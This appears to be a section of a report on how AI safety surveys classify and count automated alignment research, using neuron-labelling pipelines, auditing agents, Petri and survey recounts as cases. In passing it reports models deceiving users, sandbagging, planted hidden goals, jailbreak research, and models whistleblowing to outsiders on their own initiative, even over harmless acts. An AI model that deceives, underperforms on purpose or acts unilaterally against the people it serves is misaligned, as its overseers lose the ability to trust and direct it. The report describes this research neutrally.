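The best-known early pipeline comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published in May 2023. A language model contains many small units called neurons, and each is more active on some pieces of text than on others. Researchers used to work out what a neuron responded to by inspecting it by hand, which is too slow for a large model. OpenAI had GPT-4 do it for GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* lists three steps:

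1. GPT-4 sees passages of text with the neuron's activity marked, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 uses the description to predict how active the neuron would be on other text.
3. The researchers' software compares the predictions with the neuron's real activity and gives the description a score.

For example, if the description is "words about weddings" but the neuron is just as active on "funeral" as on "bride", the predictions will be wrong and the score will be low.

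OpenAI published GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons weren't very interesting. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than those written by people. Even a high score shows only that a description matches the neuron's activity, not that the neuron affects what the model does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* later tested whether each neuron was active on all and only the text that fitted its description, and whether it played a causal role in how the model handled that concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect.

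In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 repeated a fixed step hundreds of thousands of times, and people did nearly everything else. The paper's list of contributions credits one author with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons, another with the first scoring method, and a third with noticing that the descriptions were too broad. Still, OpenAI described the project as part of the third pillar of its alignment plan, automating alignment research.

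### Agents that test their own explanations

Because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activity into "features", each meant to represent one concept. A single autoencoder can have 16,000 features, so researchers rely on language models to label them. The website Neuronpedia publishes such labels.

A one-shot label is a guess based on the text that activates a feature most. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests its guesses. The system starts with four possible explanations of a feature, writes new text that should activate the feature if an explanation is right, and measures the activation. It then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or writes a different test. In one case, Neuronpedia had labelled a feature as responding to English contractions ending in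 "n't". The system tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and concluded that the feature responded only to "can't".

Han and colleagues compared the two methods on three models, using GPT-5 to write the explanations in both. They measured how reliably someone could use an explanation to write new text that activated the feature. On this measure, their system did better in every comparison, by 29% to 458%. It did only slightly better, and in one case no better, at predicting the feature's activity on existing text. The sample was small, with ten features from each of four layers per model.

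Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, went further by having an agent find the features too. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, for example, the agent finds candidates by comparing the model's activity on Spanish and other text. A second agent then proposes rival explanations and tests them. The revised explanations beat the original one-shot label for 64% to 83% of features, depending on which language model the agents used.

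Those percentages are less impressive than they look because up to four revised explanations competed against one original. With four, a revised explanation would come first 80% of the time even if all five were equally good. The individual cases are more convincing. One feature's original label was about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature mainly responded to informal French.

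Other agents study circuits, groups of components that together carry out a task inside a model. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 84 small circuits that came from short programs, so the researchers already knew how each circuit worked. For each component, the agent made observations, proposed a role and tested the proposal by interfering with the component. The best model put 79% of components in the correct category out of five, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common category. But when the agent had to describe the roles in its own words, no model scored above 0.59 out of 1.

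The agents were better at proposing explanations than at testing them. Stronger models usually based their hypotheses on what they had observed, then failed because their test plans were incomplete or their code crashed. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. This matters for counting because testing separates these agents from a model that only writes labels. Later models may well test their explanations more reliably.

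More freedom doesn't necessarily produce better research either. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared an agent that designed its own experiments with a model that received one batch of results and answered once. They tested both on six circuits that human researchers had already explained in published papers. The agent used its tools 6,382 times in total and did about as well as the model that answered once.

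One possible reason is that both systems ran on Claude Opus 4.1, which had memorized the published explanation of at least one circuit and could list its components without doing any experiments. But memory wasn't the only reason, because both systems did much worse when Haklay and colleagues scrambled most of the experimental results for that circuit. The published explanations also weren't always reliable. Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but that word received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

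These results mean that a surveyor can infer little about the quality of the work from how automated it was. A paper's description of its agent may also not be enough to establish how automated the work was, because an agent that recites an answer it learned in training hasn't carried out a research step, however many experiments it ran first.

### Papers that use machine-written labels

Machine-written labels are now so common that Han and colleagues treat Neuronpedia's as the baseline to improve on. Many papers on sparse features use such labels without making any claim about automation. For example, a team studying how a model refuses harmful requests might search the labels for "refusal", pick 20 features, then spend months experimenting on them by hand.

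It would be odd to call this automated research. The labels helped the team decide where to look, and the team would have noticed a wrong label once the experiments started. Including every paper of this kind would also put much of the research on sparse features into the middle count.

AI labelling is harder to classify when a paper's conclusion depends on the labels. Suppose a paper reports that 5% of a model's features concern deception, and the only evidence is a count of machine-written labels. The AI has done the classification behind the result, and nobody has checked it. A surveyor would have more reason to call that step substantial, even though the labelling process is the same.

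### Model-written evaluations

Model-written evaluations are the red-teaming equivalent of the neuron pipeline. A researcher names a tendency, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes, and a language model writes many questions to reveal it. The researcher then puts the questions to the model under test. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* credits a 2022 Anthropic paper, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, with showing that this works for large sets of tests, and says the method has since become the norm for simple question-and-answer tests.

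Those early tests varied in quality. *Improving model-written evals for AI safety benchmarking* examined the 2022 data and found invented facts, missing answer choices and questions that gave away the answer. Some models also responded very differently to machine-written and human-written questions in the same category. The human-written questions had quality problems too, so the errors don't justify returning to writing every question by hand.

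*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) automates more of the process. A researcher still chooses which behaviour to look for, but the tool generates the scenarios and measures how often and how severely the behaviour occurs. Its scores correlate strongly with the researchers' own judgments, and it reliably distinguishes ordinary models from ones deliberately made to misbehave.

### Anthropic's auditing agents

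An alignment audit is a broader investigation of a model's tendencies, including any hidden goals. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, gives two reasons for automating audits. Audits take a lot of researchers' time, and it is hard to know whether one has caught everything. Researchers can check an audit method by planting a problem in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. Human auditors can't repeat this test once they know the answer, but an agent can start afresh each time.

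Anthropic built three agents and tested them on models with planted problems.

| Agent | Task | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find a hidden goal by talking to the model, searching its training data and examining its internals | Succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% when many agents pooled their findings | Tends to fixate on its first ideas |
| Evaluation agent | Build a test for a behaviour that a researcher names | 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it | Struggles with a few subtle or rare behaviours |
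| Red-teaming agent | Hold hundreds of conversations to look for anything worrying | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours | People must review many of the conversations |

Planted problems may be easier or harder to find than ones that arise naturally, so these rates may not carry over to real audits. Anthropic also developed and tested the investigator on the same hidden-goal exercise, which could have inflated the result.

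The investigator would be hard to put in one category even if surveyors ignored automation. It looks for bad behaviour, as a red-teamer would, but Anthropic found that interpretability tools were among the main reasons it succeeded. The agents can also serve as measuring instruments. Anthropic later released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours, and ran an agent with different tools to see which ones help an auditor most. In that study, people used the agent's audits as data for studying the tools.

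### Petri

Petri, the auditing tool that Chen and colleagues used to check their agents' methods, makes this kind of testing available to other researchers. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) explains that there are far more possible misbehaviours than people could test by hand, and that each test takes a lot of engineering. With Petri, the work goes like this:

1. A researcher describes a scenario and the behaviour to look for, in a short written instruction.
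2. An auditor model invents the details, plays the people and software in the scenario, and talks to the model under test. It can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
3. A judge model scores the conversation on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user.
4. The researcher reads the most interesting conversations and revises the instruction.

Anthropic ran 111 instructions on 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied as the safest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. The scores depend partly on the judge. GPT-5, for example, rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did. To limit such biases, Anthropic used five models as both auditors and judges and averaged the scores.

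Automation can save researchers a lot of time. Anthropic's researchers spent more than an afternoon building a test of how much models rely on their written reasoning, and later rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes.

Petri's auditor chooses the next experiment, but it doesn't run a whole study. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios or research directions from scratch, so a person still had to supply the hypothesis. This may already have changed, since Chen and colleagues' agents chose their own methods in 2026.

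### Testing a product or studying misalignment

Petri's scores for the 14 models help people compare the products available at the time, but they don't explain why one model deceives users more than another. A model's scores also become much less useful when the company replaces it.

Anthropic's researchers also used Petri to study whistleblowing, in which a model reports apparent wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. They read conversations with one model, identified four factors that might matter, and varied each in controlled experiments on several models. Models reported wrongdoing more often when they were acting independently and when the organisation's leaders were involved. They sometimes reported even harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The researchers concluded that models respond partly to how the story is told, not only to the ethics of the situation.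 Unlike a table of scores, this finding could help people predict how future models will behave.

Surveys don't always separate attacking current models to see what they do from inducing bad behaviour to test theories. In Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025), the entry for red-teaming covers both.

A survey's definition of alignment determines whether a product test belongs in it. *AI Alignment* includes gathering evidence about whether a system is aligned, and under that definition a product test is alignment work. But a company that runs the same audit on every new model isn't doing new research each time, so counting each audit as a separate project would make automated red-teaming look much larger than it is.

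Product tests can still lead to discoveries. While auditing Claude 4 before its release, Anthropic's red-teaming agent found the model's "spiritual bliss" state, which nobody had planted. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran alignment tests on each other's public models, and Anthropic says it learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results. In such cases, a surveyor can count the report of a new finding and leave out the routine test that produced it.

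### Are these pipelines only tools?

The best reason to count these pipelines is that AI now does work that researchers used to do, such as describing neurons, building test scenarios and reading hundreds of conversations. According to Anthropic's *Petri* announcement, the tool handles "a significant part of the work" of building a broad understanding of a new model. A survey that excluded this work would miss a change in how much testing a small team can do.

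Leaving this work out could also bias the count over time. People tend to stop thinking of a job as research once AI does it reliably. Machine-written feature labels were a new result in 2023, and researchers now look them up on a website. If surveyors drop each kind of automation when it becomes routine, the total for automated alignment research will stay small no matter how much of the work AI takes over.

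The objection is that a tool doesn't define a research agenda. Sociologists once calculated their statistics by hand and now use software, but their work isn't classified as "automated sociology". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some observers see the use of AI in research as comparable to the switch from paper to spreadsheets. It also notes that researchers now use language models as judges throughout AI research, for example to filter training data and grade answers. If using an AI judge were enough to qualify, a surveyor would have to count a large part of the field.

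The comparison with statistical software works well for a model that does one fixed step, because people choose the step and can swap in a different model without changing the study's design. The comparison works less well for a model that chooses the next experiment. Unlike a statistics program, Petri's auditor determines what data to collect by choosing what to say to the model under test, so a different auditor would produce different evidence.

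Model judges are a harder case because they do only one step but use more discretion than a statistics program. When Anthropic had the same judge score the same conversation twice, the two sets of scores usually correlated at between 0.75 and 0.85, whereas a statistics program would give the same answer both times. Researchers therefore have to check a judge's work much as they would an assistant's, and Anthropic recommends reading a sample of the conversations by hand. But people still decide what the judge should look for and what the scores mean.

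### A test, applied to four papers

One way to choose a study's heading is to ask whether it would lose its main contribution if people had done the automated step, however long that took. Describing all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 at ten minutes each, for example, would take one person about 26 years of full-time work. If the main finding would be just as valuable if people had done the work, AI was a tool, and the paper belongs under the problem it studied. If the finding would disappear, the paper is about automation.

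The 2023 neuron paper by Bills and colleagues can reasonably be counted as automated alignment research because its main contribution was to show that one model could describe another's neurons and score the descriptions. Human assistants would probably have written better descriptions, but using them would have removed that contribution, and few people needed a complete guide to GPT-2.

Anthropic's paper on auditing agents would also have lost its contribution if people had done the audits, because it would have added results to an earlier human exercise but given no evidence that agents could do it. In that exercise, reported in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), teams of researchers investigated the same kind of model without knowing its hidden goal. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists the 2025 study under pragmatic interpretability.

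By contrast, Anthropic's report on its 2025 tests of OpenAI's models belongs under red-teaming or evaluation, not automated alignment research. Anthropic used automated auditing for part of the work, but readers wanted to know how the models behaved, and the findings would have been just as useful if people had held every conversation.

The Petri paper fits two categories, automated research and red-teaming. Its main contribution is a tool that would be pointless if people did the work, so a surveyor who allows one label should choose automated research. A surveyor who allows several could add red-teaming, because the paper's whistleblowing experiments would still be useful if people had written the scenarios and scored the conversations.

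The test is a poor measure of how much work AI does. The neuron paper passes even though GPT-4 did only a fixed step, while the whistleblowing experiments fail even though AI systems ran and scored the conversations. As automation becomes ordinary, fewer papers will be about it, so the test could exclude even a study that agents ran from start to finish. It is useful for choosing a paper's main heading, but the middle count needs a rule based on what the AI did.

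A sensible rule for the middle count is that the AI must have chosen at least some of the experiments. This would include the whistleblowing study, the auditing agents and the agents that test their own explanations of features. It would exclude papers that only use machine-written labels, model-written questions or an AI judge. It would also exclude the 2023 neuron paper, though that paper would still belong in the broad count because of its stated purpose.

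## How far does the total move when the labels change?

Automated alignment research makes up 1% to 13% of the work in Arb Research's 2025 review, depending on which headings a surveyor puts under that label. None of the surveyors has published such a figure. We did the recounts in this section ourselves, using the lists and totals that the surveyors released.

### Moving whole agendas

Arb Research lists outputs, mostly papers and blog posts, under each agenda. Outside the "Labs" section, which sorts work by company, the review has 74 agendas with 772 outputs in total. The table starts with the two agendas in which AI systems most clearly do the explaining, then adds agendas that fit the label less well. The rank is the position the combined category would have if all other agendas stayed the same.

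| Agendas under "automated alignment research" | Outputs | Share of 772 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI explanations of AIs" and "LLM introspection training" | 7 | 0.9% | Joint 42nd |
| All five agendas in "Make AI solve it" | 25 | 3.2% | 5th |
| Those five, plus "Black-box make-AI-solve-it" | 37 | 4.8% | 3rd |
| Those six, plus "Synthetic data for alignment" | 45 | 5.8% | 2nd |
| Those seven, plus "Various Redteams" | 102 | 13.2% | 1st |

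The last total is almost 15 times the first, and red-teaming supplies more than half of it. The papers are the same throughout.

Moving a whole agenda counts every paper in it as automated research, so each agenda's contribution is an upper bound. For example, "Various Redteams" includes *Call Me A Jerk*, which is about persuading AI to comply with objectionable requests. The paper adds one to the bottom row, although nothing in its title suggests that an AI system did the persuading.

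Some papers also count more than once. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* is in two of the five agendas in "Make AI solve it". The stated totals for those five agendas add up to 25 outputs, but the lists contain 24 entries, covering 23 different works.

Six of the 12 outputs in "Black-box make-AI-solve-it" are also in "Make AI solve it", including four of the five debate entries listed there. The 37 outputs in the third row are therefore only 29 different works, which moves the category from third place back to fifth.

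A program that removed duplicates by matching both title and author would miss at least one. A paper on inoculation prompting (telling a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards) appears under two agendas with different authors' names, so the program would count it twice.

### The same labels applied to people

Arb Research also estimates how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on most agendas.

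| Agenda | Outputs | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalization | 4 | 2 to 20 |
| Supervising AIs improving AIs | 8 | 1 to 10 |
| AI explanations of AIs | 5 | 15 to 30 |
| Debate | 6 | No estimate |
| LLM introspection training | 2 | 2 to 20 |
| **"Make AI solve it", total** | **25** | **20 to 80, without debate** |
| Synthetic data for alignment | 8 | 50 to 150 |
| Various Redteams | 57 | 100 or more |

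Adding synthetic data to "Make AI solve it" brings that category to 70 to 230 FTEs. This raises the number of outputs by about a third but more than triples the lower estimate of people. A surveyor who counts papers could reasonably treat synthetic data as a minor boundary case, but in a count of people it matters more than the rest of the category combined.

Adding red-teaming as well brings the total to at least 170 FTEs, with no upper limit. "Black-box make-AI-solve-it" has no estimate of its own, so it can't be added to the total. It belongs to "iterative alignment", which Arb Research puts at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". If a tenth of those FTEs went to the black-box agenda, the total would rise by at least 50.

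Even with fixed labels, the upper estimate for "Make AI solve it" is four times the lower one. That range is probably a little too wide, because adding up all the low figures and all the high ones assumes that every estimate is wrong in the same direction. The total may also count some people twice, since "AI explanations of AIs" and "LLM introspection training" share two named researchers and list the same funders.

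The FTE totals by agenda also leave out an engineering team at Google DeepMind, which Arb Research lists in its "Labs" section with "automated alignment research" as its subject. It is the only company team that the review describes this way. The totals omit it because the section gives safety staff only as a rough share of each company's workforce, not in FTEs.

### Two surveys with broader categories

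The 2026 tracker of conference papers has no subdomain for automated alignment research, so its count is zero by construction, whatever the 2,328 safety papers contain. Moving its subdomains gives these ceilings:

| Subdomains moved | Papers | Share of 2,328 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | – |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% | 6th |
| Scalable oversight and red-teaming | 450 | 19.3% | 3rd |
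| Those two, plus interpretability | 1,107 | 47.6% | 1st |

In the third row, the category is seven papers behind second-place alignment training. A surveyor who took "automated alignment" to mean automated training could also move alignment training into the category, which would bring it to 1,564 papers, or 67% of the field.

The upper bounds are even higher for the 2024 study of three AI companies. Delaney and colleagues put 31 of their 80 papers in "Enhancing human feedback", which includes debate and weak-to-strong generalization. Counting all of that category as automated alignment research gives 39%. Adding mechanistic interpretability raises the total to 50 papers, or 63%. Adding robustness and safety evaluations too, to cover automated red-teaming, raises it to 69 papers, or 86%.

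A share of 86% is implausibly high for automated alignment research within the companies' safety research in those years. It is so high because Delaney and colleagues had only 11 categories, so counting debate as automated alignment research also counts the routine work on chatbot training in the same category. With 74 agendas, a surveyor can count debate without the chatbot work.

The 13% ceiling for Arb Research's review isn't directly comparable with the tracker's 48%, because the 13% leaves out most interpretability. Adding the 202 outputs in the review's interpretability branch to the 102 in the bottom row of the first table gives 304, or 39% of the total. That is fairly close to the tracker's figure, so most of the apparent gap comes from whether interpretability is counted.

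### Sorting the papers one by one

A better estimate requires classifying each paper. The classification below uses the same three counts: narrow (AI did most of a research cycle), middle (AI chose at least some of the experiments) and broad (which adds human work whose stated purpose is to support automated researchers).

Titles alone settle some cases and leave others doubtful. The 23 different works in "Make AI solve it" divide like this:

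| Works | Number | Where they belong |
|---|---|---|
| *Automatically Jailbreaking Frontier Language Models with Investigator Agents* | 1 | Middle count |
| *Docent*, *Neuron circuits* and *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* | 3 | Possibly the middle count |
| Carlsmith's talk on automating alignment research | 1 | Broad count |
| *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* and *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* | 2 | Possibly the broad count |
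| Debate, weak-to-strong generalization and other oversight | 13 | Broad count only with an assumed purpose |
| Introspection | 3 | None of the three |

The three possible cases for the middle count are in the agenda that Arb Research associates with Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds systems to monitor AI agents, test their behaviour and interpret their inner workings. A study belongs in the middle count if one of those systems decided what to test next, but not if the system was only a tool that sorted records for a person to read. The studies' titles don't make clear which role the system had.

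The two possible cases for the broad count concern AI systems that build or improve other AI systems (recursive self-improvement, or "RSI"). Alignment research may be only a small part of what those systems do.

The three introspection papers don't qualify because a model that explains its own workings on request hasn't chosen an experiment, and none of their titles mentions automated research. Their agenda, one of the two in the smallest row of the first table, therefore adds nothing to any count.

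The red-teaming agenda is short enough to sort in full. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gives it 57 papers, but two of them appear twice, which leaves 55. Five clearly belong in the middle count:

- *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*
- *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*
- *X-Teaming*, which uses "adaptive multi-agents" to attack models over several turns
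- *RedCodeAgent*, an automatic red-teaming agent for AI systems that write code
- *Petri*, Anthropic's auditing tool

Four more are doubtful. Three have titles that suggest some automation: *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, *RedDebate* and *Active Attacks*. The fourth, the report on the tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran on each other's models, is doubtful because an automated auditor did only part of the work. The titles of the other 46 don't indicate that AI chose the attacks, though some of those papers may have automated their attacks without saying so in the title.

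By this sorting, between 9% and 16% of the red-teaming papers belong in the middle count. If the same share held for the tracker's 286 red-teaming papers, between 26 and 47 of them would qualify. This is a rough guess because papers accepted at machine-learning conferences may well use more automation than the papers and posts in Arb Research's review.

### Relevant papers under other headings

Many of the relevant papers are outside both "Make AI solve it" and red-teaming. Five titles in other agendas name the automation of alignment or safety research, or study automated researchers:

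| Title | Agenda |
|---|---|
| *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* | Black-box make-AI-solve-it |
| *Automating AI Safety: What we can do today* | Black-box make-AI-solve-it |
| *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* | Capability evals |
| *Prospects for Alignment Automation: Interpretability Case Study* | Other interpretability |
| *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* | Sandbagging evals |

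(To sandbag is to underperform on purpose.) All five belong in the broad count.

Six more titles are doubtful. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* and *HyperDAS*, which aims to automate part of interpretability, could belong in the middle count if the AI system chose its own experiments. The other four could belong in the broad count. *RE-Bench* and *PaperBench* measure how well AI systems do AI research, and *The More You Automate, the Less You See* covers the pitfalls of "AI scientist" systems, but none of the three titles is specifically about alignment. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* could be about AI systems doing safety work or about people studying those systems.

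Together, the titles give these totals for the whole review:

| Count | Clear cases | With doubtful cases | Share of 772 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Middle | 6 | 15 | 0.8% to 1.9% |
| Broad | 12 | 27 | 1.6% to 3.5% |

The shares are slightly too low because the 772 outputs include repeats and the sorted works don't. A second reader would probably disagree about several titles, and reading the papers in full would settle many of the doubtful ones. The broad count would rise by 15 works to 42, or 5.4%, if we assumed that all the oversight papers (debate, weak-to-strong and similar) in "Make AI solve it" and its black-box counterpart were meant to help automated researchers.

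The narrow count is zero largely because of timing. Arb Research's review covers work up to the end of November 2025, and Anthropic's two projects with Claude agents came out in 2026. Adding both would bring the narrow count to two, or about 0.3%.

The category "Make AI solve it" is a poor stand-in for automated alignment research, even though its 25 outputs are close to the broad count of 27. The two groups have only seven works in common. Ten of the 12 clear cases are outside the category, and 16 of the 23 works inside it don't qualify unless the surveyor assumes a purpose that the title doesn't mention.

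### Ranks depend on the other categories too

If only the clear cases are counted, automated alignment research would be joint 44th among the agendas on the middle count and joint 20th on the broad count. Adding the fifteen doubtful titles moves it from the upper third of the list to fifth on the broad count. So few titles can move it that far because more than half of the agendas have fewer than ten outputs.

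Merging agendas into one category also raises that category's rank. In the first table, automated alignment research ranks first with 102 outputs, but its agendas are merged while interpretability is still split into 14. Merging those 14 would give interpretability 202 outputs and move it to first place.

Arb Research's seven top-level branches allow a fairer comparison. The second column shows the branches as they are, and the third moves all the agendas from the first table's bottom row into one branch.

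| Branch | Outputs now | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | 222 | 202 |
| White-box safety (interpretability) | 202 | 202 |
| Evals | 183 | 126 |
| Theory | 65 | 65 |
| Multi-agent first | 62 | 62 |
| "Make AI solve it", or automated alignment research | 25 | 102 |
| Safety by construction | 13 | 13 |

The branch rises from sixth place to fourth. The same 102 outputs can therefore put automated alignment research first or fourth, depending on how finely the surveyor divides everything else, so a rank is almost meaningless without a list of the other categories.

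### Labels compared with missing papers

Surveys can also miss papers. When Delaney and colleagues corrected their code, the total rose by 19 papers, from 61 to 80. That is fewer than the 31 papers that would move if only the label for "Enhancing human feedback" changed.

Missing papers affect the estimated size of the field more than they affect shares. Suppose Arb Research found only half of the relevant outputs, and the missing half had the same mix of subjects. "Make AI solve it" would grow from 25 outputs to 50, but its share would still be 3.2%. The share changes only if surveyors miss some kinds of work more often than others.

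They probably do miss automated research more often, because companies do much of it internally. Suppose the review missed ten papers in which AI agents chose the experiments. Adding them would raise the number of clear cases in the middle count from 6 to 16, and their share from 0.8% to 2.0%. The largest ceiling would rise only from 13.2% to 14.3%. Missing papers can therefore change a strict count proportionally much more than a loose one.

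Labels are the bigger problem for anyone comparing published totals, since going from the clear middle count to the largest ceiling multiplies the total by 17. A surveyor who has already settled on a strict definition would probably improve the count more by looking for more papers than by refining the definition further. Neither step would help the tracker, whose total for automated alignment research will stay at zero until its makers create a category for it or record who did the work.

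Changes in labels can also look like growth. Moving the eight synthetic-data outputs into automated alignment research raises that category's total from 37 to 45, an increase of 22%. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year. If one year's survey excluded those outputs and the next year's included them, the category would appear to grow about as much as the field does in a year, even if nobody had published anything new.

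## Which counting rule handles overlapping work best?

Many alignment papers fit several headings, so every survey needs a rule for giving out credit. There are four main options:

1. **One label:** the surveyor files each paper under the heading that fits best.
2. **Full credit:** the surveyor gives a paper every label that fits, and the paper counts once under each.
3. **Split credit:** the surveyor gives a paper every label that fits, but the labels share one paper's worth of credit.
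4. **Separate fields:** the surveyor records who did the research, what it was for and what problem it studied in three columns, and adds up each column on its own.

### Five papers under four rules

Suppose a survey covers five papers, all invented for this example.

| Paper | Who did the research | Stated aim of helping automated alignment research | Problem studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Agents search for better ways to train debating models | AI, for most of the cycle | No | Scalable oversight |
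| B. Theorists prove a result about debate | People | No | Scalable oversight |
| C. An agent writes and tests explanations of a model's features | AI chose the experiments | No | Interpretability |
| D. Researchers test whether AI critiques help people find errors in physics papers | People | Yes, as the main purpose | Scalable oversight |
| E. An agent looks for hidden goals in a chatbot, partly by examining its internals | AI chose the experiments | No | Red-teaming, and also interpretability |

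The first three rules give these totals:

| Label | One label, problem first | One label, automation first | Full credit | Split credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated alignment research | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.83 |
| Scalable oversight | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Red-teaming | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| **Sum** | **5** | **5** | **10** | **5** |

The one-label rule needs two columns because "best fit" doesn't settle these cases. A surveyor who sorts by problem counts none of the five papers as automated alignment research, while one who puts automation first counts four. Both columns add up to five, so either looks complete, and readers can't tell which preference the surveyor applied unless the survey states it.

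With full credit, someone looking for interpretability papers finds both. But the totals no longer show how many papers there are, and percentages become ambiguous, since automated alignment research has 80% of the papers but only 40% of the labels.

Split credit brings the sum back to five, but the individual figures are hard to interpret. A total of 1.83 could come from three, four or five papers, depending on how many other labels they have. The equal shares are also arbitrary. Papers A and D each add half a paper to automated alignment research, although agents did most of the work in A and none of it in D. If the surveyor added a heading for debate, paper A would have three labels, and the total for automated alignment research would fall to 1.67 even though the research hadn't changed.

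Separate fields produce a grid instead of a list:

| Main problem studied | AI did most of the cycle | AI chose some experiments | People did the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | A | – | B and D |
| Interpretability | – | C | – |
| Red-teaming | – | E | – |

The narrow count is one paper, the middle count is three, and the broad count is four because it adds D for its purpose. Unlike the lists, the grid also shows that people did two of the three oversight papers and neither of the other two. But the grid gives no single ranking to quote, and it leaves out paper E's interpretability work because E still has two problems in one column.

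Readers can work out every total in this example from the full record of all five papers, but they can't reconstruct that record from the totals.

### Full credit in medical research

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has the same difficulty on a much larger scale. It reports its spending on 332 research areas, diseases and conditions. According to NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026), these categories overlap, so the amounts don't add up to 100% of the research it funds.

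NIH counts each project at its full cost in every category it fits. Its example is an imaginary project called "Depression in older men with diabetes", which could go under depression, ageing, mental health and diabetes. If the project cost $1 million, it would add $4 million to the total across categories. Some categories are entirely inside others, as breast cancer is inside cancer, and some projects don't fit any category.

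NIH considered dividing the project's cost among the four categories but rejected the idea because it knows of no accurate and uniform way to do so. It also argues that leaving the project out of any category would make that category's list incomplete.

Full credit also works well when categories are added. NIH started with 215 for 2008, and NIH (2026) lists 16 new ones for 2025, including four for stem cell research. Full credit leaves the older totals unchanged, whereas split credit would have taken money from any older category that shared projects with a new one. This matters for alignment surveys because most would have to add automated research to an existing list.

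Whichever rule they choose, alignment surveyors could copy two of NIH's practices. NIH publishes the list of projects behind each total, so readers can remove the repeats. And when it changed its method for 2025 to reduce double counting between funding sources, it recalculated the previous two years for every category the change affected by 2% or more. Without the recalculation, readers could have mistaken drops caused by the new method for budget cuts.

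### Separate fields in research statistics

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the Frascati Manual to help governments collect research statistics. The manual distinguishes a project's subject from its objective.

OECD's *Concepts and definitions for identifying R&D* (2015) groups projects by subject, based on the knowledge they draw on, what they study, their methods and their areas of application. OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015) has a second list for objectives, with entries such as health, energy and defence. Its example is a project to develop fuel cells that can power military equipment in remote places. The content is energy-related engineering, but the defence ministry funds the project and its primary objective is defence. A statistician can record both facts by using separate fields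 for subject and objective.

The second list needs its own counting rule because some projects have several objectives. A government might fund an aircraft mainly for military use but also to increase exports. The OECD lets countries record every objective in their own systems but asks them to report only the primary one internationally, with the option of adding a secondary one. Analysts can use the secondary objectives to test how much the totals depend on which objective is treated as primary. Separate fields reduce the overlap, but a surveyor still needs one of the simpler rules within each field, as paper E showed.

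The OECD gets research objectives from government budgets because researchers are the least likely to provide them. An alignment surveyor could similarly look for a paper's purpose in the description of the grant that paid for it. This wouldn't help with most company research, which has no public grant.

The OECD manual fits automated research badly in one respect. It treats human input as essential to creativity, so a project needs a researcher's contribution to qualify as research and development. Anthropic's two agent studies would qualify, since people chose the problems and built the tests. But on a literal reading, a study that agents conceived, ran and reported alone wouldn't appear in research statistics.

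### How weights changed a climate total

A surveyor who splits a paper's credit could give more to its main purpose than to a minor one. Many governments count climate aid in roughly this way, starting from the OECD's "Rio markers". According to the OECD's *Increasing transparency between climate and development finance* (2024), climate is a "principal" objective if it is fundamental to a project's design, and a "significant" objective if it is important but not one of the main reasons for the project.

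The OECD considers these markers descriptive, not quantitative. But governments have to report amounts of money under the UN climate convention, so most multiply each project's cost by a weight. OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied* (2024) found that 20 donors use fixed weights. All except Switzerland count principal projects at 100%. For significant projects, most use between 30% and 50%, but Czechia, Iceland, Poland and Slovenia use 100%. A $10 million project with climate as a significant objective would add $3 million to Canada's total or $10 million to Poland's.

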